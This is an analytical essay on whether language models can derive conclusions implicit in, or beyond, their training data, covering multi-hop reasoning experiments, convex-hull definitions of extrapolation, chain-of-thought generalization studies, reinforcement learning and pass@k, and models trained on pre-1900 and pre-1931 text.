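A question linked by a country might ask for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is. A question linked by a year might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year somebody was born. The two have the same logical form, but models do better on questions linked by a country. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because training text more often presents facts about countries together. The overall scores are low mainly because about 96 per cent of the questions are linked by a year. Only 166 are linked by a country, so the high scores on those questions come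 from a much smaller sample.

Longer chains require far more practice. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on facts about invented people and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" There were 20 possible relations, so each further step multiplied the number of possible questions by 20. The table shows how many training questions a model needed to answer at least 80 per cent of new ones. The ranges reflect the amounts the researchers tried:

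| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | at most 20,000 | at most 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 to 200,000 | 12.5% to 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 to 2,000,000 | 6% to 12.5% |

The number of training questions needed grew exponentially with the number of steps. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough even for four-step chains. The difficulty therefore came from the number of combinations rather than the length of the chain. Teaching shorter chains first reduced the amount of training needed but did not eliminate the growth.

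As the chains get longer, the models appear to need a smaller share of the possible questions, which means that they weren't just memorising answers. They identified the people in a chain one after another in successive layers, and Yao and colleagues prove that a model that works this way needs more layers for longer chains. Still, each of the 100 people the questions began with appeared in many training questions, so the experiment doesn't contradict Karmim and colleagues, whose models failed on people who hadn't appeared in any combination during training.

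### What larger models can do

Evans calls a more recent set of tests a notable update on this work. The tests, from January 2026, use real facts in unlikely combinations, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
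| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. With four steps, every model scored at or near chance. But when Claude Opus 4.5 could reason in writing first, it got 96.8 per cent of the questions right and did about as well on four steps as on two.

The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. The test used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is still a small chance that hidden reasoning raised the scores. Gemini's failure on four-step questions makes this less likely, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too.

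Gemini's scores also depended on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt after the question. Without them, it scored 46 per cent on two-step questions and 18 per cent on three-step questions. The numbers are irrelevant to the answer, but the network performs calculations for each token it reads, so they may have let it do more computation on the question.

These results show that language models can chain unrelated facts in a single pass, although the ability seems to need a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with models trained from scratch on ordinary web text. On a very simple two-step question about birth years, most did little better than guessing. Only the largest, with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 per cent. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of its advantage.

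### Why writing out the steps helps

Writing out the steps made a large difference in most of these experiments. GPT-4o answered 92.8 per cent of Yang and colleagues' questions when it could write down the link between the two facts, but 7.6 per cent when it couldn't.

Balesni and colleagues suggest a reason. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. To combine the facts in one pass, it has to use its internal representation of the output as an input, and that may not match the representation it learned to respond to. If it writes "Hay" down, it can read the name like any other word. The next pass also starts from the first layer, so it no longer matters which layer stores each fact. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the failure of the experiment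 that rearranged the layers, since putting the facts in the right order would not remove the mismatch.

A model's ability to reason silently still matters when it can write out its steps. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can take two steps internally for every step it writes could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same amount of text.

Whether a model can reach an entailed conclusion therefore depends on the extraction procedure. The conclusion that Russ's spouse was born in Showing follows from two short sentences, with no suppositions of the kind D'Agostino and Floridi count. Balesni and colleagues' models could reach it only if they could write one name first, even though the data and weights were the same either way. Anyone who says that a conclusion was implicit in what a model had learned therefore needs to say whether the model was allowed to write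 anything down. A model's failure to answer immediately is poor evidence that the conclusion wasn't implicit.

### False conclusions from the same mechanism

A model that connects separate facts can also connect unrelated ones. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If a model learns that someone who lives in Paris speaks French, and that Raul also lives in Paris, it may correctly conclude that Raul speaks French. If it learns instead that this Parisian programs in Java, it may conclude that Raul does too.

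They tested five models with between seven and nine billion parameters. Each learned one fact about every person in a list of invented names, such as a city, and a second fact, such as a language, about only a fifth of them. The second fact always went with the first, so that everyone in the same city had the same language. The researchers then checked how highly the model ranked the matching second fact for everyone else, among ten candidate answers. A score of 0 means that the matching answer always came first:

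| Pair of facts | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

A model guessing at random among all ten candidates would average 4.5. Only five of the ten were of the right kind, so a model that knew to name a colour but picked one at random would average 2. Some of the scores are therefore hardly better than guessing. But at least one model learned each of the arbitrary pairings fairly well, and as few as four examples of a pairing could be enough.

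Huang and colleagues trace the effect to a tendency of the training method. They prove that training a simplified one-layer network favours the solution that is simplest by a certain mathematical measure, and that this solution links the two facts whether or not they are related. Ma and colleagues prove that, in a similar network, learning to reverse facts with the help of sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" is equivalent to the task of linking two facts. The tendency that leads a model to a valid conclusion about Alice and her husband could therefore also lead it to an unfounded one about Raul and Java.

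"Hallucination" is a slightly harsh word for what happened in the experiment. Wherever the training data gave people's programming languages, everyone in the same country used the same one. Someone who knew nothing about countries or programming could reasonably expect the next person there to use it too. The conclusion is unreasonable only in light of the background knowledge that where people live does not determine which programming language they use. The models had almost certainly seen plenty of evidence for this in their earlier training, but a handful of new examples outweighed it.

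## Inside and outside the training distribution

Critics of language models often say that they only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between examples they have already seen. Marcus's claim that networks generalise reliably only within their training distribution is a more careful version of this. Both claims need a boundary between inside and outside, and researchers draw it in at least three ways:

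- The convex hull of the data is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples, with no negative weights. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.
- The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives a probability above zero.
- A new combination is an input whose parts all occur in the training data, though never in that arrangement.

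An input can be inside one of these boundaries and outside another. If all the training examples lie on a circle, for instance, its centre is inside the hull but outside the support.

### Almost everything is outside the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as a new sample falling inside the convex hull of the training data, and shows that this almost never happens with realistic data.

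Suppose a researcher has measured the height of 100 people. The next person from the same population will fall between the shortest and the tallest with probability 99/101, or about 98 per cent. If the researcher measures 1,000 unrelated traits, the next person will be within the observed range on all of them with probability (99/101)^1000, or about two in a billion. The hull lies within those ranges, so the chance of landing in it is even smaller.

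Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem from 1988 about points spread evenly through a ball with *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of earlier points exceeds

> 2^(*d*/2) / *d*

For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points. Even a tiny colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

Real photographs don't fill the space evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues tested them too. They took a network that represents each image as 512 numbers, picked some of those numbers at random, and measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. For ImageNet, which has about a million training photographs, the share was 90 per cent with 10 numbers, 26 per cent with 20 and 1 per cent with 30. With all 512 it would be practically zero. Yet networks classify such images very well, so under this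 definition they routinely extrapolate successfully.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that this happens even when the training and test data come from the same source, because most of a high-dimensional object's volume lies near its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99 per cent of the volume lies within the outer 5 per cent of the radius.

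A defender of the interpolation claim could reply that new images are only slightly outside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the extent of extrapolation for one standard image collection at about 27 per cent of the hull's diameter, and argues that the boundaries a network learns inside the hull still work a little way beyond it. That is plausible, but it makes the difference between inside and outside a matter of degree. Problems inside the hull can also be hard. The number 1,591 lies between 1,590 and 1,592, but knowing that both of those are divisible by 2 doesn't help to find its factors, 43 and 37.

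Text raises a further difficulty because sentences can't be averaged directly. Someone has to turn them into numbers first, and whether a new text is inside the hull depends on how they do it. If they describe each text by its length alone, nearly every new text will be inside, but if they use 512 numbers, nearly all will probably be outside.

### Everything is possible for a model

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

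> *P*(token) = e^*z* / (the sum of e^*z* over all tokens)

Because e^*z* is always greater than zero, every token has some chance of coming next, so every text short enough to fit in the model's output, including any proof, has some chance of appearing. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights. Saying that a model "could already" produce a proof, in the sense that the proof had a non-zero probability, therefore doesn't distinguish that proof from any other text that fits, or a trained model from an untrained one.

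The size of the probability is more informative. Take one particular proof of 500 tokens, and suppose that the model gives its tokens an average probability of 0.1 (a geometric mean, since the probabilities multiply). The chance of sampling that proof in one attempt is

> 0.1^500 = 10^−500

A computer making a billion billion attempts every second since the Big Bang would have had a chance below 10^−464 of printing it.

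That figure is for one exact wording, though. Even if the average token probability were 0.9, the chance of any particular 500-token text would be about 10^−23, so almost any long text a model writes was very unlikely beforehand. A theorem may have an enormous number of acceptable proofs, and their combined probability is what matters. Researchers can't list all the proofs, but they can estimate this probability by having the model try many times and measuring how often it succeeds.

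In practice, users often set some probabilities to zero. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes for their probabilities to add up to, say, 95 per cent, and discards the rest. Some texts are then impossible to generate, but the user can make them possible again by changing the setting, without altering what the model has learned.

The support of the training data is no better as a boundary. Every new sentence falls outside it if it includes only the actual examples, but almost nothing does if it also includes everything that the people who wrote them might have written instead.

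### The novelty horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make one of the most explicit recent arguments that models cannot go beyond their data. On their account, a task lies beyond a model's "novelty horizon", where it can't perform reliably, if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. The task requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
2. It requires causal reasoning that the correlations learned in training do not encode.
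3. It concerns something that first became known after the training data end.

They also hold that anything a model produces is "a recombination or interpolation of patterns already present" in what it learned.

The results on images contradict the claim that models can only interpolate, which would be a real limit if it were true. The claim that models recombine patterns is much harder to deny, since every English text recombines known words and every formal proof recombines axioms and rules. But recombination in this sense limits very little, since it also includes Euler's proof about the bridges of Königsberg.

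Taken literally, the first condition would put nearly every photograph that an image classifier labels correctly beyond the classifier's horizon. Kimuya and colleagues also conflate two boundaries. They define the support as the points with non-zero probability, but then say that in practice it amounts to the hull and its immediate neighbourhood.

The second condition is close to circular. The probabilities a model has learned to give to possible continuations define what its correlations "encode." Without an independent way to check what they encode, we can only judge whether they encode enough to handle a causal problem by seeing whether the model handles it correctly, so we can't use the condition to predict whether it will.

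The third condition is partly right, since computing can't replace a measurement that nobody has made. But old information determines many things that people learn only later, such as the dates of eclipses. It may also determine whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, which is still an open question.

Kimuya and colleagues tested their account on a short circuit containing diodes. They asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write a program that would generate data for the experiment, and compared the output with real measurements. Real voltage and current readings each have their own noise, so they never agree perfectly with the resistance, and the typical mismatch was about 0.006 ohms. In the generated data, the mismatch was about 5 × 10^−17 ohms, which is rounding error, because the program had computed one quantity from the other. When the prompt described the full procedure, all the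 generated readings stayed below 0.3 volts, missing the range where the diodes make the circuit non-linear.

These are good reasons not to accept invented data as measurements, and the researchers' checks would help detect fraud. But the flaws are weak evidence of a limit built into language models. Adding separate noise to the voltage and the current takes a line or two of code, and a student who forgot to add it would produce the same flaw.

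### Familiar steps in new combinations

New combinations of familiar parts are the most useful of the three boundaries, because researchers can build experiments around them. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the data contained. They used two operations: "rotate" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate string before the answer.

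On familiar combinations they got everything right. On new ones, the results were strange:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the first case, the models shifted correctly and then apparently rotated when they should have shifted again. In the second case, they performed the operations in the order they had practised, and the answer was still correct because the order doesn't affect it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning can be a "mirage" that comes from memorised or interpolated patterns and breaks down under even moderate changes.

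However, in the first case every training example that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so the rule "after a shift, always rotate" fitted the data as well as "do what the second instruction says". This is Goodman's problem again, and the models seem to have learned the wrong rule. Zhao and colleagues found that the models quickly learned the missing combination when it made up about 1.5 in 10,000 training examples. They take this as further evidence that the models depend on patterns in the data. It also suggests that the models could already perform both operations and lacked only evidence of which rule was meant.

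Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. They measure how far the test is from the training data by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of cases. It runs from 0 to 1. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, the theorem is

> test error ≤ training error + 2*B* × distance

where *B* is the largest error possible. Once the distance reaches one half, the theorem says only that the error is no greater than some number that is at least *B*, which is true of any model. If the test consists entirely of combinations that never occur in training, the distance is 1. The theorem therefore guarantees good results close to the training data, but it doesn't predict bad ones far away.

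In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to the study on other grounds. He argues that applying fixed operations is computation and not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice that it has gone wrong. He also thinks that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to tell us much, and that people reason badly outside their field too. His point about size is somewhat weaker now that the current version of the study includes models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports similar trends. The comparison with people is a fair response to the word "mirage", but it doesn't explain this failure, because anyone who had learned to rotate and to shift could shift twice.

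A more recent experiment gives better grounds for doubting the general conclusion. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an existing model with four billion parameters, on five operations such as reversing a sequence of symbols or removing duplicates. They then tested it on chains of up to nine operations:

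| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3-step chains, written out | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3- and 5-step chains, written out | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3- and 5-step chains, answers only | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

No model had seen a nine-step chain in training, so the total variation distance between the training and test data was 1 for every model. Accuracy on the test still ranged from 5.7 to 90.4 per cent. Since the distance was the same for all the models, the difference in accuracy must come from how they were taught.

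Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain the successes. A chain usually fails because one of its steps fails, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the errors on the individual steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of each step but not on the number of steps. If each step resembles the steps in training, a model can get through a long chain that doesn't resemble any chain in training. A score of 90.4 per cent on nine steps corresponds to about 98.9 per cent accuracy per step.

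This works only if each written step contains everything the next one needs. The models normally copied out the current sequence and the remaining operations at each step. When Liang and colleagues left some of this out in a related experiment, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4 to 67.6 per cent. Practice with short chains also mattered. The model trained only on single steps was about 97 per cent accurate per step in three-step chains but only about 85 per cent in nine-step chains, so each step was harder in a longer chain. But the practice chains didn't have to include every operation. When the researchers confined one operation to single-step examples, the models still scored between 67 and 87 per cent on nine-step chains, depending on the operation.

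Comparisons between written steps and direct answers need care because models may write out steps even when asked not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 models not to show working, and the models still answered at length about a third of the time. For one leading commercial model, chain of thought seemed to add only 2.7 percentage points on a mathematics test when the researchers simply asked for a direct answer, but 16 points when they began the model's answer and cut the answer off after a few words. Liang and colleagues trained their comparison models to give only the answer, which should largely avoid this problem.

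### What the model can see

Whether a problem is new to a model can depend on how much of it the model sees at once. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two networks of the same design on the same calculations. The networks evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One network read the whole written calculation as it grew, while the other opened a fresh context for each subtask, solved it there, and passed back only the answer.

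On calculations no longer than those in training, both were almost perfect. On longer ones they were not:

| Length, compared with the longest in training | Separate contexts | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| more than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Yang and colleagues prove that a network reading the full calculation could follow the same method as one with separate contexts, using few extra resources, but it seems to have learned something else. To find out what, they planted shortcuts in the training data, for example by making the final answer always equal to a value that appeared earlier in the calculation. They then tested the networks on calculations where the shortcut no longer held. Across six such experiments, the networks that read the full calculation were right at most 15 per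 cent of the time, and gave the answer suggested by the shortcut in 70 to 99 per cent of cases. The networks with separate contexts had no access to the shortcut, and were right at least 86 per cent of the time.

A long calculation is therefore outside the training distribution for a network that reads all of it, but may be inside for a network that reads one familiar subtask at a time. Yang and colleagues' guarantee for separate contexts covers only subtasks that occurred in training. This fits the decline in performance on the longest calculations, where some subtasks were longer than any the network had seen. The networks were also small, and the training data showed them how to divide up each problem.

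Success on longer chains doesn't logically prove that a model has learned the rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) argues that a network may match a rule perfectly over a finite range of cases and depart from it on infinitely many harder ones. No finite test could then reveal the difference, and extra training data would only produce "a bigger mirage". But requiring such proof would also rule out concluding that any person can add. Teachers reasonably conclude that some of their pupils can, even though nobody has ever been tested on infinitely many sums and everybody makes mistakes on sums that are long enough.

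### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers and its successful attempts become more likely. Models trained this way do much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether they learn new ways to reason or only become more likely to use abilities the base model already had.

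Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

> pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Averaged over a set of problems, this can rank two models differently depending on *k*. Suppose there are just two problems, A and B:

| Model | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
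|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but with 128 the base model is ahead because it occasionally solves B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than the version trained with reinforcement learning when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts gradually fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained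 models used.

With so many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a test of school mathematics, the base model had solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also used perplexity to measure how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. Perplexity is 1 divided by the average token probability, so an average probability of 0.1 gives a perplexity of 10. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, like the base model's most typical ones. This supports their conclusion, although they checked the perplexity of only 16 solutions to each of two problems.

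By contrast, a model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its own base model at every *k* tested. Its new reasoning came from the DeepSeek-R1 solutions in its training data.

Two other studies from 2025 support the opposite view. *ProRL* continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and reported that the trained model solved some problems on which the base model failed in every attempt. The DELTA study used families of programming problems that the starting model never solved. After a long period with almost no reward, accuracy on some families rose abruptly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same claim and attributes the gain to a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks.

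A curriculum could produce such a result by making a model more reliable at steps it can already take. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, so for practical purposes it cannot solve the problem. Training on the full problem would achieve nothing, because the model would never receive a reward. But if the model first practises on shorter problems until each step succeeds with probability 0.9, it will solve the full problem about 35 per cent of the time.

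The two sides could therefore both be right about the models they tested, since they ask different questions. Yue and colleagues ask what a base model can solve in some hundreds of attempts when a program picks out the correct one. That is a substantial ability, but a user without such a program can't use it, because they would have to find the one good answer among a hundred bad ones. *ProRL* and DELTA ask whether training can make a model reliable at something that was out of reach in this sense. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a model solve problems its base model can't.

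Neither side can show that a solution was strictly impossible for the base model. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that 1,024 attempts will all fail. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, and they avoid it by keeping *k* at 1,024 or below. This limit is sensible but somewhat arbitrary, and their conclusions depend on it. Their conclusions also depend on the sampling settings, because they used top-p sampling at 95 per cent, which ruled out some solutions completely.

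If a model counts as already having any ability it could show given unlimited attempts, then reinforcement learning can never add an ability to any model. Nobody would say that AlphaZero could play chess before training, even though its network, which began with random weights, gave some small probability to every legal move and so to every game it later played.

Whether a solution is in the training data also depends on which model a claim is about. A model's attempts during reinforcement learning count as training data, so a solution that earned a reward is in the finished model's data, even if no person ever wrote it and the base model would almost never have found it.

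## Scientific theories and models trained on old texts

Researchers can control what a model's data contain by stopping the data at a date before a known discovery. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed doing this with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. He would train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it found the theory by itself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He proposed that passing this "Einstein test" would be a sign of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

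General relativity treats gravity as a curvature of space and time. Its central equation is

> *R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = −*κT*ᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature, the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it, and *κ* is a constant. No text from 1911 states this equation, and the evidence available then didn't entail it, because that evidence was also consistent with other theories. In 1913, for instance, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory in which gravity doesn't bend light, and nobody measured the bending until 1919. If general relativity was implicit in what people knew, it was implicit as the best explanation, which a reasoner has to reach by abduction.

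If a model passed the test, that would show that the texts of 1911 were enough for a reasoner other than Einstein to reach the theory, given the model's inductive bias and the information in its prompt. It would also refute the claim that language models can't make such discoveries. Even if the theory was already implicit in the texts, as a sceptic might object, it was then implicit for Einstein too, and people don't think less of him for that. Failure would be much harder to interpret, because a model can fail through lack of skill even if the texts are sufficient.

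The choice of 1911 also makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein began from an idea he had in 1907, that acceleration and gravity have the same effects. He published it soon afterwards and returned to it in a 1911 paper, so a thorough corpus would include the idea.

### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that a language model would fail. The title of Zahavy's *LLMs can’t jump* (2026) refers to a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by the deduction of their consequences. The argument runs roughly like this:

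1. Einstein reached general relativity by induction, deduction or abduction.
2. Induction needs plenty of data, and he had too little.
3. Deduction starts from axioms, so it can't produce them.
4. He therefore used abduction.
5. Language models lack the mechanism for this kind of abduction.
6. So a language model with Einstein's knowledge could not have invented the theory.

Zahavy is right that measurements gave little reason to replace Newton's theory. In that theory, a body's inertial mass *m*ᵢ determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass *m*₉ determines how strongly gravity pulls it. A falling body accelerates at

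> *a* = (*m*₉ / *m*ᵢ) × *g*

where *g* is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown that the two masses were equal to about one part in a billion, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which differed from Newtonian predictions by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. This was reasonable, since the same kind of inference had led them to Neptune in 1846. Zahavy concludes that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce.

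But a language model learns from text, and by 1911 the texts contained theories as well as measurements. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 implies that no influence can travel faster than light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. Zahavy accepts that a conflict between theories motivated Einstein and that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies might find one, although he calls the signal weak. An anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News disagrees, pointing out that Oliver Heaviside had already modelled gravity on electromagnetism in 1893 and that special relativity then created further problems. If energy has mass, for example, a body's mass changes as it speeds up past a star, and equations like those of electromagnetism can't describe its path. An anonymous comment carries no authority, but physicists did know that special relativity conflicted with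 Newton's gravity.

A learner can also aim for more than accurate predictions. Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the experiments with simulated orbits, suggests judging AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain (Zhang, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese report on a feature in the journal Nature). By that standard, Newton's theory did have a fault, because it required inertial and gravitational mass to be equal without explaining why.

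Zahavy goes too far in claiming that nobody can deduce axioms, because an axiom of one theory can be a theorem of another. His conclusion still holds, since the evidence of 1911 was compatible with several theories. By 1913 deduction could achieve more, because Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann had a list of requirements, including that gravity and acceleration be indistinguishable and that the theory agree with Newton's where gravity is weak. They came very close to the right equation, but wrongly decided that it disagreed with Newton's theory in that case and took two more years to return to it. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the theory and might also catch the mistake. So general relativity was nearly a deductive consequence of the 1913 requirements, though they allowed a further term, which Einstein added in 1917.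 Most of these requirements did not yet exist in 1907.

A recent case supports Zahavy's confidence in models' ability to deduce. The physicist Andrew Strominger chose an open problem that several collaborators had failed to solve, but that he understood well enough to state clearly. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model quickly reasoned through it, and that Strominger wasn't sure he could have solved it without unlimited time. But Strominger gave the model the question, and much of the work in 1907 was finding the question.

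The claim about abduction is the weakest part of the argument. Language models already reason abductively in modest ways. For example, GPT-4o sometimes inferred from German replies that it was the chatbot Pangolin. Zahavy himself says that ARC-AGI puzzles require an abductive leap, because the solver must infer a hidden rule from two to five examples.

Zahavy replies that such puzzles leave out imagined physical experience. Einstein pictured somebody falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also pictured a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor rises to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that the physicist was in a real gravitational field. Zahavy argues that a language model cannot make this inference because it handles the words of physics without access to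 the things they refer to.

This may accurately describe how Einstein got the idea, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to get it. Books of the time stated that all bodies fall at the same rate. Anyone who works out what happens in the lift finds the same pattern, and can compare the two without having felt either. Admittedly, it is much easier to see that the comparison matters once somebody has made it.

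Zahavy is also inconsistent about which models the argument covers. He calls a modern language model "structurally incapable" of the jump in the paper's opening summary, but concludes only that "current" models could not have invented the theory. A structural limit would also apply to later models of the same kind, however large or well trained. Zahavy's evidence is about particular models, such as ones that struggled with arithmetic in 2024 and the orbit models that missed Newton's law. The orbit models did much better in the follow-up with a different input format. Zahavy proposes adding a world model, a simulated environment in which a system can intervene and watch the results. That might well help, but a language model that can write and run a physics simulation already has part of this remedy.

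Events since January 2026 have made the structural claim harder to defend. Mullainathan told Nature that the AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances was real conceptual progress, because the model introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But he said it still combined ideas from the existing literature, unlike Einstein's jump. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to physics. Chang (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a Russian translation of a New York Times article, reports that AI has revolutionised some areas of mathematics but that physics is different. Zahavy's conclusion is therefore plausible for the models of early 2026, but the paper doesn't establish that no language model could ever make the jump.

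### A model from before 1900

The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried something like the Einstein test. His model, called Machina Mirabilis or GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained only on text from before 1900. Hla hoped it would produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. According to Zhang, Hla gave the model the thought experiment about the lift and descriptions of physical observations, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

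One of the model's answers about the photoelectric effect included the idea that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light delivers its energy in packets, or quanta. But the model usually failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of its sources that showed no understanding of how the phenomena were related.

Even the good answer omits most of Einstein's idea, which specifies how much energy each packet carries. For light of frequency *f* this is *hf*, where *h* is a constant named after Max Planck. An electron therefore leaves the metal with at most

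> *E* = *hf* − *W*

where *W* is the energy it needs to escape. It follows that brighter light of the same colour frees more electrons but doesn't give any of them more energy. Nothing of the kind follows from the statement that light consists of pulses. The statement may not even go beyond the training data, since Newton thought that light was made of particles and nineteenth-century books often discuss this view.

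### Talkie

Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and legal cases. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes two early experiments with it.

One experiment measured how much later events surprised the model. The researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from The New York Times and calculated

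> surprise = −log₂ *P*(text) / length of the text in bytes

where *P*(text) is the probability that Talkie gives to the description. Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A naive reading is that the near future was partly implicit in the old texts and the distant future was not.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes another historical model, trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840, and tests it on chronicles that scholars compiled later. The model's surprise rose gradually for later years, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up most of its training text for the period end in 1820. Models without that cutoff also showed a rise, including one whose training data contained a chronicle used in the test. The measure seems to track how much training text a model had about each year. Talkie's surprise at the 1950s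 may likewise reflect unfamiliar names and words more than a failure to predict events.

The other experiment tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program them. Levine and colleagues gave models of different sizes, all trained on pre-1931 text, a few sample programs in Python and 100 attempts at each problem in a standard test. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which contains a lot of code, but they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were single lines or small changes to the sample programs. In the best example, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

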